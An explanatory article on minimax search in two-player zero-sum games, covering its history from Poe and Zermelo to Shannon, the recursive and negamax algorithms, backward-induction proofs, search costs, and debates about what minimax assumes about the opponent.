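# Minimax search as a model of two opposed optimisers

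## What are game trees, zero-sum games and strategies?

Minimax search is a method for choosing moves in two-player games such as chess, draughts and noughts and crosses. A program that uses it looks ahead through the moves each side could make, assuming that it will always choose what is best for itself and that its opponent will always choose what is worst for the program. It then plays the move that leaves it best off under that assumption. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used this method.

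One such program contains two optimisers with opposite goals. Here, an optimiser is anything that picks whichever available option scores highest on some measure. It doesn't have to be clever or conscious, so a few lines of code that return the largest number in a list are an optimiser. In minimax search, the program picks the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's turns. Picking the lowest score is the same as picking the highest after reversing the signs.

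### Positions, plies and leaves

A position is everything about the current state of a game that affects what can happen next. In noughts and crosses, the marks on the nine squares are enough to specify it. A chess position includes more than the arrangement of the pieces. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) also includes the side to move, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects the right to castle), the last move (which may allow a special pawn capture), and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, because fifty moves without either make the game a draw.

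A game tree can start from any position. Each legal move is a branch to a new position, each reply is a branch from there, and so on until every line of play ends. The tree's nodes are positions, and the nodes where the game is over are its leaves. A ply is one move by one player, so a full move in chess, which includes both White's turn and Black's, is two plies. The branching factor is the number of legal moves in a typical position.

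Noughts and crosses offers nine choices at the first ply, eight at the second, and so on, and its complete tree has 255,168 leaves, which a computer can search almost instantly. Chess has a branching factor of about 30, a figure Shannon took from averages over master games. That gives roughly a thousand possibilities for each pair of plies and about 10¹²⁰ lines of play over a game of forty moves a side. A machine that examined a million of these every second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. The number of distinct chess positions is far smaller, around 10⁴³ by Shannon's estimate, because many different orders of moves lead to the same position.

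A program needs scores to compare leaves, usually +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The scores are always from the perspective of the player for whom the program is choosing. That player, called MAX, wants a high score, and the opponent, MIN, wants a low one. One score is enough for both players because the game is zero-sum. *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) defines a zero-sum game in its glossary as a two-person game in which the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so if MAX gets +1, MIN gets −1.

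Chess and noughts and crosses also have perfect information, meaning that both players see the whole position and all earlier moves. Card games do not, and neither does Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which the players cannot see each other's pieces. Unlike backgammon, chess and noughts and crosses involve no chance once play begins.

### Looking ahead alone and looking ahead against someone

Take a game of noughts and crosses with three squares left. MAX plays crosses and has the move. The digits mark the empty squares.

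```
X  O  O
4  X  6
7  X  O
```

MIN threatens to take square 6 and complete the right-hand column. The whole remaining tree has six leaves.

| MAX takes | MIN takes | What follows | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | MIN has the right-hand column | −1 |
| 4 | 7 | MAX takes 6 and has the middle row | +1 |
| 6 | 4 | MAX takes 7; no line | 0 |
| 6 | 7 | MAX takes 4 and has the middle row | +1 |
| 7 | 4 | MAX takes 6; no line | 0 |
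| 7 | 6 | MIN has the right-hand column | −1 |

Suppose first that MAX chose every move, including those for noughts, just as someone planning a route or solving a sliding-tile puzzle chooses every step. Looking ahead would then mean finding the best leaf and playing the moves that lead to it. Squares 4 and 6 would be equally good, because both lead to a +1.

But MIN makes every second move. If MAX takes 4, the +1 is still in the tree, but MAX cannot reach it because MIN will take 6 and win. Square 7 fails in the same way. Only square 6 avoids a loss, and it leads to a draw if MIN plays carefully or to a win if MIN is careless. At the first ply, MAX chooses the set of options that MIN will pick from, so the best outcome in that set matters less than the one MIN will choose.

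A lone planner needs only a list of moves, but MAX needs a strategy, a complete plan that names a move for every position in which MAX may have to choose. A good strategy here is to take 6 and then whichever of 4 and 7 MIN leaves. Its guarantee, the score it secures whatever MIN does, is 0. MIN can hold MAX to 0 by answering 4 with 6, 6 with 4 and 7 with 6. Both guarantees are 0, and this shared number is the value of the position.

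### Poe's objection

An early argument about chess machines centred on the need for a strategy rather than a fixed list of moves. From the late eighteenth century, showmen toured with the Turk, a cabinet with a mechanical figure, built by Wolfgang von Kempelen, that played good chess against all comers. Edgar Allan Poe watched it in Richmond, Virginia, and in April 1836 published an essay arguing that a person was operating it from inside.

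Part of Poe's proof was general. In the passage reprinted in History of Information's *Edgar Allan Poe Explains the Operation of von Kempelen's Turk*, he compared the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating engine. Each step in arithmetic and algebra follows inevitably from the data, so one can imagine gears that carry it out, but in chess no move necessarily follows from the one before. Poe argued that even if the automaton's own moves were fixed in advance, they would be disrupted by "the indeterminate will of his antagonist".

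Poe was right that the Turk had a chess master hidden in it, but his general argument rules out less than he supposed. It shows that no fixed list of moves can play chess, but it does not rule out a machine that has a reply ready for each move the opponent might make. Such a machine must let the result of one step decide the next, an ability later known as conditional branching. History of Information notes that Babbage went on to design this into the Analytical Engine. By 1914 the Spanish engineer Torres y Quevedo had built a device that played king and rook against a lone king and forced checkmate whatever moves its human opponent chose.

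Later in the same Southern Literary Messenger essay, Poe argued almost the reverse. He noted that the Turk sometimes lost, whereas a pure machine "would always win", since the principle that let it win one game would let it win all of them. Shannon called this a plain non sequitur, because it is much harder to build a machine that never loses than one that wins now and then. The argument also fails for perfect machines, because no machine can force a win from the start of a game that is a draw with best play on both sides, such as noughts and crosses.

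### What Zermelo proved about chess

Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician best known for his work on set theory, discussed chess in a 1912 lecture published the next year. *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (Schwalbe and Walker, 1997) includes an English translation, in which Zermelo asks whether one can define the value of a position, and the best move in it, in a mathematically objective way, without appealing to notions such as the "perfect player".

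Zermelo argued that White can force a win from a position within a given number of plies exactly when there is a non-empty set of continuations with two properties. First, every continuation in the set ends in a win for White within that number of plies. Second, wherever Black could have moved differently in one of them, the set contains another that is the same up to that point and then follows Black's alternative. MAX has no such set in the noughts and crosses position above. A set containing the winning continuation 6, 7, 4 would also have to contain one that begins 6, 4, and that one is a draw.

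This directly addresses Poe's difficulty, because the set already provides for every choice Black could make, whatever the reason for it, if any. Zermelo then defined a similar set of continuations in which White avoids losing, and so sorted positions into those where White can force a win, those where White can at least force a draw, and those where White can only delay defeat.

Zermelo was more interested in how long a forced win can take. He claimed that it never needs more moves than the game has positions. He argued that a longer win would repeat some position, and that White could win sooner by making the later move at the first occurrence. In 1927, Dénes König pointed out that this argument fails because Black need not reply the same way both times. König and Zermelo both supplied sound proofs, and László Kalmár soon extended the result to games with infinitely many positions.

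Historians differ slightly over how much of the three-way result Zermelo established. Schwalbe and Walker treat his two sets as the basis of all the modern versions. Larson (2008), in *Introduction to Zermerlo's 1913 and 1927b*, notes that Zermelo never showed that Black has a winning strategy when White cannot hold out, and credits Kalmár with the full proof. The textbook *Game Theory*, by Maschler, Solan and Zamir, instead attributes the three-way result for chess to John von Neumann. The fairest division of credit is that Zermelo stated the result and Kalmár proved it. Nobody has worked out which of the three cases holds for the opening position of chess. Zermelo remarked that an exact answer would rob chess of its character as a game.

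### Von Neumann's theorem and what the tree needs

Zermelo asked what a player can force, while von Neumann, in a 1928 paper, asked how a player should act to get the best result in games in general, from roulette to bridge. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, describes how he defined a game as consisting of chance events with known probabilities and free choices. The rules fix who makes each choice and what that player knows at the time. Each player has a payoff function that determines their gain, and the gains sum to zero. Von Neumann then introduced the strategy, a complete plan that allows for everything the player might learn during play. Each player can therefore choose a strategy before play starts, without knowing what the others have chosen, so any game, however long, reduces to a single round of simultaneous choices.

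With two players, the plans form a table, with MAX's as rows and MIN's as columns. In the noughts and crosses position, MAX has three plans, one for each first move, because the last square is forced. MIN has eight, because it must choose one of two replies to each of MAX's three moves. The highest score MAX can guarantee by choosing a row is 0, and the lowest score MIN can hold MAX to by choosing a column is also 0.

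In many games these two numbers differ. When players must choose without seeing each other's choice, as in rock, paper, scissors, any fixed plan loses to an opponent who guesses it. In his minimax theorem, von Neumann proved that the two numbers become equal if the players may use mixed strategies, meaning that they choose among plans at random with set probabilities.

Minimax search does not rest on this theorem, though it is often said to. When the players take turns, see everything and must finish in a finite number of moves, one can start at the leaves and work back to the present position, taking the highest score where MAX moves and the lowest where MIN moves. This is called backward induction, and it gives each position a value without randomising. The mathematician Harold Kuhn stated the general result in 1953, that a two-person zero-sum game with perfect information always has a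 solution in unmixed strategies. Kuhn credited Zermelo, but Schwalbe and Walker show that Zermelo did not argue by backward induction. They tentatively trace the first such proof to the 1944 book by von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. That book also treats backward induction separately from mixed strategies. Its contents list, hosted by the MAA (Mathematical Association of America), gives games with perfect information their own section, with induction as the method.

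### Shannon's chess program

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, cited the 1944 book for the three-way result and called it an existence theorem. A perfect player exists in principle, but no practical method is known for finding its moves. Shannon imagined two such players looking at a chessboard, after which one resigns or they agree to a draw.

One can sometimes settle a position's value, at least partly, without search. Shannon gave the example of a version of chess in which a player may pass. White can always get at least a draw, because White either has a winning first move and makes it, or has none and passes, leaving Black with the mirror image of a position that held no winning move. In Nim, a game of taking matches from piles, a short calculation on the pile sizes fully settles whether a position is won or lost. A machine that uses this rule can play perfectly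 by looking one ply ahead and maximising. It needs no MIN, because the rule already accounts for everything the opponent could do.

Chess has no such known rule, and its tree is too large to work back through. Shannon therefore proposed stopping after a fixed number of moves and scoring the positions there with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates a position's value from features such as the pieces left on each side. He observed that good players already follow variations to a quiet position, judge it, and choose the line that turns out best against an opponent who is trying to make it turn out badly.

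Written out for one move by each side, White should choose the move *i* that achieves

max over *i* of (min over *j* of *f*(*P*ᵢⱼ)),

where *P*ᵢⱼ is the position after White's move *i* and Black's reply *j*, and *f* is the evaluation function. Shannon's illustration has three moves for White and three replies to each, so nine positions to score. The lowest scores in the three groups are +1, −7 and −6, and White plays the move that secures +1. Looking two moves ahead gives max min max min. Shannon stressed that the order of these operations matters, because the players choose in a definite order and each reply comes with the previous move in plain view.

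In his 1950 paper, Shannon outlined how a general-purpose computer could store the board as numbers, generate the moves and carry out the alternating maxima and minima, but he did not include a finished program.

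## How does minimax choose a move?

Shannon's alternating maxima and minima reduce to one rule for every position in the game tree. A position's children are the positions one move ahead of it, and V(*p*) is the value of position *p* from MAX's point of view.

- If the game is over at *p*, V(*p*) is the score.
- If MAX is to move at *p*, V(*p*) is the highest value among the children.
- If MIN is to move at *p*, V(*p*) is the lowest value among the children.

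The rule defines values in terms of other values, but it is not circular, because each child is one ply closer to the end of the game. As a program it takes a single function that calls itself:

```
function value(position):
    if the game is over:
        return the score for MAX
    if MAX is to move:
        best = -infinity
        for each child of position:
            best = max(best, value(child))
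    else:
        best = +infinity
        for each child of position:
            best = min(best, value(child))
    return best
```

The infinities are placeholders that the first child always replaces. To choose a move, the program runs the function on each child of the current position and plays the move that leads to the child with the highest result.

### A tree with nine leaves

In an example game of two plies, MAX chooses A, B or C, and MIN then chooses one of three replies. The scores are points for MAX, so they can be any numbers.

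```
MAX to move                    3
                 /             |             \
MIN to move    A = 3         B = 2         C = 1
              /  |  \       /  |  \       /  |  \
Reply        1   2   3     1   2   3     1   2   3
Score        3   5   4     2   9   9     1   4   8
```

The function searches depth-first, following each line of play down to a leaf before trying an alternative. It starts with A, reads 3, 5 and 4, and returns 3, because MIN moves there and takes the lowest value. B then returns 2 and C returns 1. Both are lower than 3, so the value of the game is 3 and MAX plays A. MAX rejects B even though it contains both 9s, because MIN would choose the first reply and leave MAX with 2.

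The expected line of play is A followed by reply 1. Chess programmers call this the principal variation. In the textbook *Learning to Play*, which covers game-playing programs, Plaat (2026) calls it the critical path and defines it as the path of nodes with the same value as the root, the position at the top of the tree. Here all three positions on the path have the value 3.

### One function for both players

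The maximising and minimising halves of the function differ only in the direction of the comparison. Because the game is zero-sum, a program can instead score each position from the point of view of the player to move. Both players then reverse the signs of the children's values and take the highest. Programmers call this form negamax.

```
function negamax(position):
    if the game is over:
        return the score for the player whose turn it would be
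    best = -infinity
    for each child of position:
        best = max(best, -negamax(child))
    return best
```

MAX would move next at the leaves of the nine-leaf tree, so the scores there keep their signs. At A, MIN reverses the signs and takes the highest of −3, −5 and −4, which is −3. In the same way, B gives −2 and C gives −1. MAX then reverses those signs and takes the highest of 3, 2 and 1, which is 3, so it moves to A, as before.

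Negating the score at every ply works only if the turn passes at every ply. In Kalah, a board game in which some moves earn another turn, the program must negate the score only when the turn passes to the other player.

### Why every such game has a value

In every two-player zero-sum game with perfect information and a finite tree, backward induction shows that each side can force the value *v* that the function returns for a position. MAX has a strategy that guarantees at least *v*, and MIN has a strategy that holds MAX to at most *v*.

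The proof is by induction on the length of the longest remaining line of play. If that length is zero, the game is over and *v* is the score, so the claim holds. Now suppose the claim holds for every position with at most *n* plies remaining. Then each child of a position with *n* + 1 plies remaining has a value, and each player has a strategy that secures it.

If MAX is to move, let *v* be the highest of the children's values. MAX can guarantee at least *v* by moving to a child with that value and then following the strategy that secures it. Whichever child MAX picks, MIN can follow the strategy that holds MAX to that child's value, which is at most *v*. If MIN is to move, the same argument works with the roles swapped and the lowest value in place of the highest. The claim therefore holds for *n* + 1 plies, and so for games of any finite length.

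Only one number can have this property. If *v* and *w* both did, MAX could play the strategy that guarantees at least *v* against the MIN strategy that holds MAX to at most *w*, so *v* could not exceed *w*. The same argument with *v* and *w* swapped shows that *w* could not exceed *v*, so the two are equal.

MIN sees MAX's move before choosing its own, which requires perfect information. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, illustrate this with Matching Pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If both show at once, no fixed choice is safe, as in rock, paper, scissors. If they take turns, the second player sees the first coin and can always win.

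A finite tree guarantees that the induction has somewhere to start. Chess has strictly met this condition only since July 2014. François Labelle points out in *Number of possible chess games at the end of the n-th ply*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), that the older fifty-move and repetition rules end a game only if a player appeals to them, while a newer seventy-five-move rule applies automatically. Chess still had a value under the older rules. Apt and Simon cite a 2002 proof by Christian Ewerhart that avoids backward induction and also covers games like chess in which endless play counts as a draw.

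For chess, where the only scores are +1, 0 and −1, the theorem implies that White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. Apt and Simon prove this differently. They first prove by induction that in a game without draws one player must have a winning strategy, then apply that result to chess twice. If every draw counts as a win for Black, then either White can force a real win or Black can force at least a draw. If every draw counts as a win for White, then either Black can force a real win or White can force at least a draw. Together, these results leave only the three cases.

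*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) illustrates backward induction with a small game. Two players take turns choosing a whole number from 1 to 10, and the first to bring the running total to 100 or more wins. Anyone who faces a total from 90 to 99 can win at once. A player who faces 89 must lose, because every choice leaves the opponent a total in that range. Anyone who faces a total from 79 to 88 can move to 89 and win, so a player who faces 78 loses as well. The losing totals continue down in steps of 11 through 67, 56, 45, 34, 23, 12 and 1. The first player wins by opening with 1 and then answering each number *n* with 11 − *n*.

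### A plan, not a line of moves

That rule is a complete strategy, since it specifies a reply to any number the second player picks. The solution of the nine-leaf tree is also a pair of complete strategies, although the principal variation shows only two of the moves.

MIN's plan has to name a reply to each of A, B and C, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible plans. Only the plan that always gives reply 1 holds MAX to 3 points. Suppose MIN planned to answer A with reply 1 but B with reply 2. A would still score 3, but MAX's best response would be B, for 9 points. Whether A is the right move therefore depends on how MIN would reply to B and C, even though MIN never makes those replies if MAX plays A.

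Each player's plan can be drawn as a part of the tree. MAX's part contains one move wherever MAX chooses and every move wherever MIN chooses. In this example it contains A and its three leaves, 3, 5 and 4. The lowest is 3, so MAX can get at least 3. MIN's part contains every move for MAX and one reply to each, with leaves 3, 2 and 1. The highest is 3, so MAX can get no more than 3. The two parts share one line, the principal variation. Plaat calls the two parts solution trees and shows that together they are the least a program must examine to be certain of the value. Here they contain five of the nine leaves, and pruning methods exploit the fact that the other four cannot change the value.

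Backward induction also gives plans that are best from every position, not just the start, including positions that arise only through a mistake. Suppose MIN's second reply to A led to one more choice for MAX, between 5 points and 3. A plan to take the 3 there would still guarantee 3 overall, but backward induction takes the 5. Game theorists call a pair of such plans a subgame perfect equilibrium, a concept due to the economist Reinhard Selten. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone, and in a subgame perfect equilibrium this holds from every position onwards. Apt and Simon prove that backward induction, with every possible way of breaking ties between equally good moves, generates exactly the subgame perfect equilibria. In a zero-sum game these all have the same value, so tie-breaking can change the plan but not the score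 it secures.

A minimax program normally finds the value of the current position, plays one move, waits for the reply and searches again from the new position. Because the function can search from any position, the program can answer every reply without storing its answers in advance.

### What a full search costs

Suppose every position has *b* moves and every line of play lasts *d* plies. The tree then has *b*ᵈ leaves and 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ positions in total. The function visits each position once. With *b* = 30, about 97% of the positions are leaves, so the running time is roughly proportional to *b*ᵈ. Each extra ply multiplies the work by *b*, so in chess a machine a thousand times faster can search only about two plies deeper in the same time.

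Memory use grows far more slowly. While the function examines a leaf, it needs to store only the line that leads there and the best result so far at each position along it. In the nine-leaf tree, that is at most three of the thirteen positions at a time. Cafiero (2026) stresses in *Minimax*, a set of course notes, that the program never holds the whole tree in memory, because it generates positions from the rules as it goes. According to lecture slides from UC Irvine, memory use is roughly *b* × *d* if the program lists all the moves at each position on the current line, and roughly *d* if it generates them one at a time. For ten plies of chess, listing all the moves means storing about 300 of them.

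Time is what rules out a full search of chess. OEIS lists exact counts of the possible sequences of moves from the opening position:

| Plies | Sequences of moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 400 |
| 3 | 8,902 |
| 5 | 4,865,609 |
| 10 | 69,352,859,712,417 |
| 15 | about 2 × 10²¹ |

In August 2026 the programmer Peter Fors reported, in *Hashed perft on a single Ryzen 9 9950X3D*, counting all 69 trillion ten-ply sequences on one desktop processor in 25.7 seconds. ("Perft" is chess programmers' name for such a count.) His program stored positions it had already reached, so it did not follow every sequence separately, and it did not score or compare anything. Even at that rate, fifteen plies would take about 24 years, and Shannon's 10¹²⁰ lines of play about 10¹⁰⁰ years. Shannon's own "over 10⁹⁰ years" was a large understatement, since a million lines a second would take about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years.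 Fleck, in *Games*, notes for a course at the University of Illinois, assumes 35 moves per position and games of 100 plies, which gives an even larger tree of about 10¹⁵⁴ positions.

Given the rules of chess, the short function above would in principle settle whether White can force a win, but in practice it would never finish. The answer would also be too long to write out as a full tree. A complete plan for White contains one White move and about thirty Black replies at each turn, which makes about 10⁵⁹ lines over forty moves.

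Working backwards through distinct positions can take much less work than searching every line of play, because there are far fewer positions. The race to 100 has more than 10³⁰ lines of play but only a hundred totals at which anyone has to move, so a person can solve it by hand. The method also reduces the work for chess, but not enough to make a full solution practical. Shannon considered a dictionary giving the correct move for every possible chess position, but rejected it as equally impractical because there are too many positions to list.

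## What does minimax assume about the opponent?

Wherever MIN moves, the minimax function takes the lowest value among the children. People interpret this step either as a prediction that the opponent will find the reply that is worst for MAX, or merely as a guarantee that no reply can leave MAX with less.

Sources treat minimax either as a prediction of how the opponent will play or as a guarantee of a minimum payoff. *Minibal* (2026), a paper on game-playing programs, describes values passing up the tree "under the assumption of optimal play by both sides". The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Minimax principle*, instead defines the principle as each player's tendency to obtain "the largest sure pay-off". When a program plays a beginner, the prediction of optimal play is false, but the guarantee still holds.

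American military doctrine in the 1950s drew a similar distinction. It told commanders to plan around what the enemy could do, rather than an estimate of what the enemy would do. O. G. Haywood, who compared this doctrine with game theory in 1954, gave the Battle of the Bismarck Sea as an example. In 1943 the American general George Kenney had to decide where to look for a Japanese convoy, which could sail north or south of New Britain. Kenney's staff estimated that searching in the north would allow two days of bombing whichever way the convoy went. Searching in the south would allow three days if the convoy went south, but only one if it went north. Kenney searched in the north, which guaranteed two days without any forecast of the Japanese choice, and the convoy did go north.

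### Why the guarantee holds against anyone

Backward induction has already shown that MAX can force the value *v* of the starting position, and this holds whatever kind of opponent MIN is. Suppose MAX has searched the whole tree and always moves to a child with the highest value. MAX's moves then leave the value unchanged, and MIN's moves can only keep it the same or raise it, because every child of a MIN position is worth at least as much as the position itself. When the game ends, the value is the score, so MAX scores at least *v*.

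The proof does not depend on how MIN chooses its moves. MIN may be a world champion, a beginner, someone moving at random or someone trying to lose. Whenever MIN picks a weaker reply than its strongest, the value rises, and MAX keeps the gain because it continues to play minimax from the new position.

The guarantee's conditions apply to the program rather than the opponent. The program must have a complete list of legal replies, score finished games correctly, and keep playing as well as it planned to. A full search scores a win that needs thirty exact moves as +1, but a program that can't find all thirty during play isn't guaranteed to win.

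### Why the minimax move may not be the best one

No strategy has a better worst case than minimax, but another strategy may do better against a particular opponent. In the nine-leaf tree, where MAX chooses A, B or C and MIN then chooses one of three replies, the minimax move is the worst of the three against an opponent who replies at random.

| MAX plays | Possible scores | Against the strongest reply | Average against random replies |
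|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 4 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2, 9, 9 | 2 | 6.67 |
| C | 1, 4, 8 | 1 | 4.33 |

MIN does not have to play very badly for B to be the best response. Suppose MIN finds the strongest reply with probability *p* and otherwise chooses between the other two with equal probability. A is then worth 4.5 − 1.5*p* on average and B is worth 9 − 7*p*. B is better unless *p* is above 9/11, or about 82%.

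A strategy's exploitability is how much less than the minimax value it gets against an opponent who knows it and replies perfectly. B guarantees 2 and A guarantees 3, so B's exploitability is 1. Whether MAX should choose B anyway depends on how much MAX knows about MIN, and the tree contains no information about that.

### Three premises

Minimax's prediction holds only if MIN's goal is the exact opposite of MAX's and MIN makes no errors. If the search stops before the game ends, MIN must also judge positions as the program does.

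Even in chess, the players' goals may not be opposite. A player who must win the last game to take a tournament may value a draw no more than a loss, and so will avoid a safe drawing line that minimax predicts. A parent playing a child may want the child to win. The guarantee still holds in both cases, because it covers every reply, whatever the opponent's motive. But it may no longer be a sensible aim, since players whose interests partly agree can often both do better than their guarantees.

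With a full search, if MIN plays a different move than the search predicted, MAX still gets at least the predicted result. A perfect program can therefore assume that every opponent is perfect, and the only drawback is that it may miss chances to win more.

The third premise makes no difference in a full search, because the rules fix the scores at the leaves. When the search is cut short, an evaluation function supplies the scores instead. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) defines the result as the value of the leaf that the players would reach if they played optimally according to those scores. Minimax therefore assumes that MIN will choose by the program's estimates, though a real opponent may judge the same positions differently.

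Suppose MIN has two replies, which the program scores at +0.2 and +0.5 for MAX, so it predicts the first. The opponent, however, scores the second at −0.4 for MAX and plays it. MAX is then 0.3 better off than predicted if the program's score is right, but 0.6 worse off if the opponent's is.

The simulated MIN also looks less far ahead than a real opponent running the same program. In a six-ply search, MIN's first reply is chosen by looking ahead five plies, and its second by looking ahead only three. The real opponent starts a new search each turn and can look ahead six plies.

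A cut-off search still guarantees that MAX, by sticking to its plan, can force a position at the edge of the search that the evaluation function scores at *v* or more, whatever MIN does. Whether that position is really worth *v* depends on the function. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013) points out that the procedure "minimaxes estimated values", which generally gives a different result from estimating the minimax value. The opponent's skill matters indirectly, because a stronger opponent is more likely to steer towards positions that the function overrates for MAX.

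### Where the second optimiser is

The real opponent, whether a person or a program, takes no part in the search and affects the result only by making a move. MIN is an optimiser inside MAX's calculation, and it shares MAX's evaluation function and blind spots.

The minimum of a list is at least *v* exactly when every number in the list is at least *v*, so taking the minimum at a MIN node is a way of checking every reply. At a MAX node, only one move needs to reach *v*. The claim that a position is worth at least *v* therefore does not refer to the opponent's intentions. It means that there is a move for MAX such that, for every reply, there is a move for MAX such that, for every reply, and so on, the final score is at least *v*.

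Some computer science courses teach this version first, under the name AND-OR search. MAX's positions are ORs because MAX needs only one good move, and MIN's positions are ANDs because every reply has to be acceptable to MAX. To find out only whether MAX can force a win, the program needs no numbers and can abandon a move as soon as it finds one reply that prevents the win. Zermelo's definition of a forced win has the same form.

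### Is minimax the rational choice?

A guarantee of 3 is not by itself a reason to turn down a good chance of 9, so any argument that a rational player should play minimax needs a further premise. Most such arguments add a belief about the opponent.

Later theorists found von Neumann and Morgenstern's own arguments for minimax play weak. Brandl and Brandt (2019), in *Justifying optimal play via consistency*, quote Michael Bacharach's 1987 verdict that they were "suggestive rather than apodictic", meaning that they fell short of proof. In one of these arguments, MAX should choose as though MIN will see MAX's strategy before replying. Bacharach saw no convincing reason to suppose this. In chess, MIN sees each move but not MAX's plan for the rest of the game, and may not find the best reply to a move it sees.

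Daniel Ellsberg had attacked the same argument in 1956. According to Zappia (2015), in *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox*, Ellsberg's "reluctant duellist" declines to follow the theory because she doubts that her adversary will follow it. Ellsberg thought that players' uncertainty about what others believe about them was almost universal.

*Why you should minimax in two-player zero-sum games*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, tries to repair the argument by stating its assumptions. It considers a MAX who believes that MIN is well informed and rational, whatever MAX does. Well informed means that MIN has accurate beliefs about the result of the strategy it actually plays. Rational means that MIN takes an action if it believes that action is better than all the others. Let V(*a*, *b*) be the score when MAX plays strategy *a* and MIN plays strategy *b*, and let *a*\* and *b*\* be the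 strategies that guarantee the value *v* to each side.

1. MIN could play *b*\*, which holds the score to at most *v* whatever MAX does.
2. If V(*a*, *b*) were above *v*, MIN would know it, and would know that *b*\* was better. A rational MIN would not then play *b*. So V(*a*, *b*) is at most *v*, whatever *a* is.
3. If MAX plays *a*\*, the score is at least *v*.
4. So MAX cannot do better than *a*\*.

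The third step is just the guarantee, which requires no belief about MIN. The prediction is in the second step, which has two gaps. The first is minor. The post defines a rational player as one that takes an action it believes is better than all the others, which doesn't cover a player who sees two equally good actions. The argument needs a slightly stronger rule, that MIN never takes an action it believes is worse than another.

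The other gap is more serious, because the assumption of accurate beliefs covers only the strategy MIN actually plays, and the post explicitly leaves MIN's other beliefs unconstrained. MIN must therefore work out the game to know what *b*\* would achieve. This is reasonable to expect in noughts and crosses, but in chess nobody knows what *b*\* is, so a player can be rational and well informed in the post's sense and still play something worse.

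Where the argument works, it shows only that *a*\* is at least as good as any alternative. According to the post, MAX may play something else if it is sure of getting *v* anyway. The argument also requires MAX to be certain about how MIN will play. In the nine-leaf tree, a MAX who is 80% sure that MIN will find the strongest reply, and expects it to choose randomly between the other two otherwise, should play B, which is worth 3.4 on average against 3.3 for A.

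In two-player zero-sum games, it is always consistent to assume that each player knows the other is rational and that their beliefs are correct. Ismail (2022) proved that these assumptions can contradict each other in general n-player games.

Other theorists have reached minimax play from different starting points, but not from rationality alone. Brandl and Brandt call that inference "premature". They impose three requirements on a player:

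- The player ignores duplicate options that always pay the same.
- If one strategy is right in each of two games that call for the same play from both sides, it stays right when a coin toss decides which of the two they play.
- The player never settles on an option that pays less than some other option whatever the opponent does.

They prove that anyone who meets these requirements, and believes that the opponent does too, must play a strategy with the highest possible guarantee. The result still depends on a belief about the opponent.

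Rothe considers a rational player whose opponent may not be rational, and who has no theory or past pattern to suggest what that opponent will do. If the player dislikes this kind of uncertainty, the rational choice is to secure the best worst case. This is the most natural defence of the guarantee reading, but a player who is willing to gamble, or who has watched the opponent play before, has no such reason to prefer A to B.

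### Learning from a surprising move

The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a different criticism, about players who can't search the whole tree. When a strong opponent makes a move that looks bad, a sensible player suspects a trap, but an ordinary minimax search scores the new position with the same evaluation function as before and rates it as good for MAX.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the opponent's strength can matter. Suppose the opponent makes a move that seems to lose a piece. In 1 in 50 positions where such a move is available, it hides a tactic that the program has missed. A strong opponent plays the move half the time when the tactic is there, and 1 time in 200 by mistake when it isn't. The probability that the tactic is there and the opponent plays the move is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, and the probability that it isn't there and the opponent plays the move anyway is 0.98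 × 0.005 = 0.0049, so the move is a trap about two times in three. If a beginner plays the move 1 time in 10 whether or not the tactic is there, it is a trap only 1 time in 50.

Ngo suggests valuing each position given that the opponent chose to go there. A queen sacrifice is strong evidence of a trap if the opponent had plenty of good alternatives, but weak evidence if their position was hopeless. Share dealers face a similar problem because a buyer may know something they don't, and they allow for this in the prices they quote. The method is hard to apply to a game tree because the evidence a move provides depends on the moves the opponent turned down, so each estimate depends on many others.

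One correct reply to Ngo is that unlimited minimax does not have this problem. A full search already accounts for every tactic the opponent could have seen, so knowing that the opponent chose a move does not change the position's value. Ngo accepted the point and limited the claim to players with bounded resources.

However, the reply does not cover Ngo's advice to seek tricky positions when behind and solid ones when ahead, and to exploit an opponent's style. This advice would still be useful to a player who could evaluate every position perfectly. If a minimax program searches to the end and finds that every move loses, it rates a move that sets the opponent a difficult problem no higher than one that loses at once.

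### Ties

Equal values are common in full searches. In noughts and crosses, all nine opening moves have the value 0, because the second player can always force a draw. But some openings are harder to answer than others. If the first player opens in a corner, only one of the eight replies, the centre, keeps the draw. If the first player opens in the centre or on an edge, four of the eight do. Against someone who picks the first reply at random and plays perfectly afterwards, a perfect player wins seven times in eight with a corner opening and half the time with any other. Because minimax scores all nine openings at 0, a typical program keeps whichever one it examined first.

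The same would happen in chess on a vast scale if the game is a draw, as most experts believe. A chess-engine author known online as cosmobobak reports that top programs draw with each other from the normal starting position, with a chance of victory below 1%. Engine competitions therefore start from positions that favour one side, and each pair of programs plays every position twice, swapping colours.

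cosmobobak distinguishes two players that could both be called optimal. The first never makes a move that worsens the theoretical result, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest. It would treat nearly every opening move as equal, and Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, would find it easy to draw with. The second picks whatever move scores best on average against its actual opponent. cosmobobak guesses that the two would be thousands of points apart on the Elo scale, which chess players use to measure strength, when tested against Stockfish. On that scale a lead of 400 points already means an expected score of about 91%.

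Programmers can remove some ties by changing the scores. If a win is worth 1,000 points minus one for each ply it takes, minimax chooses the quickest win and, when it is losing, the slowest defeat. This does not break ties between draws. It also measures delay against a perfect opponent, and the line that lasts longest is not always the hardest for a human opponent to win.

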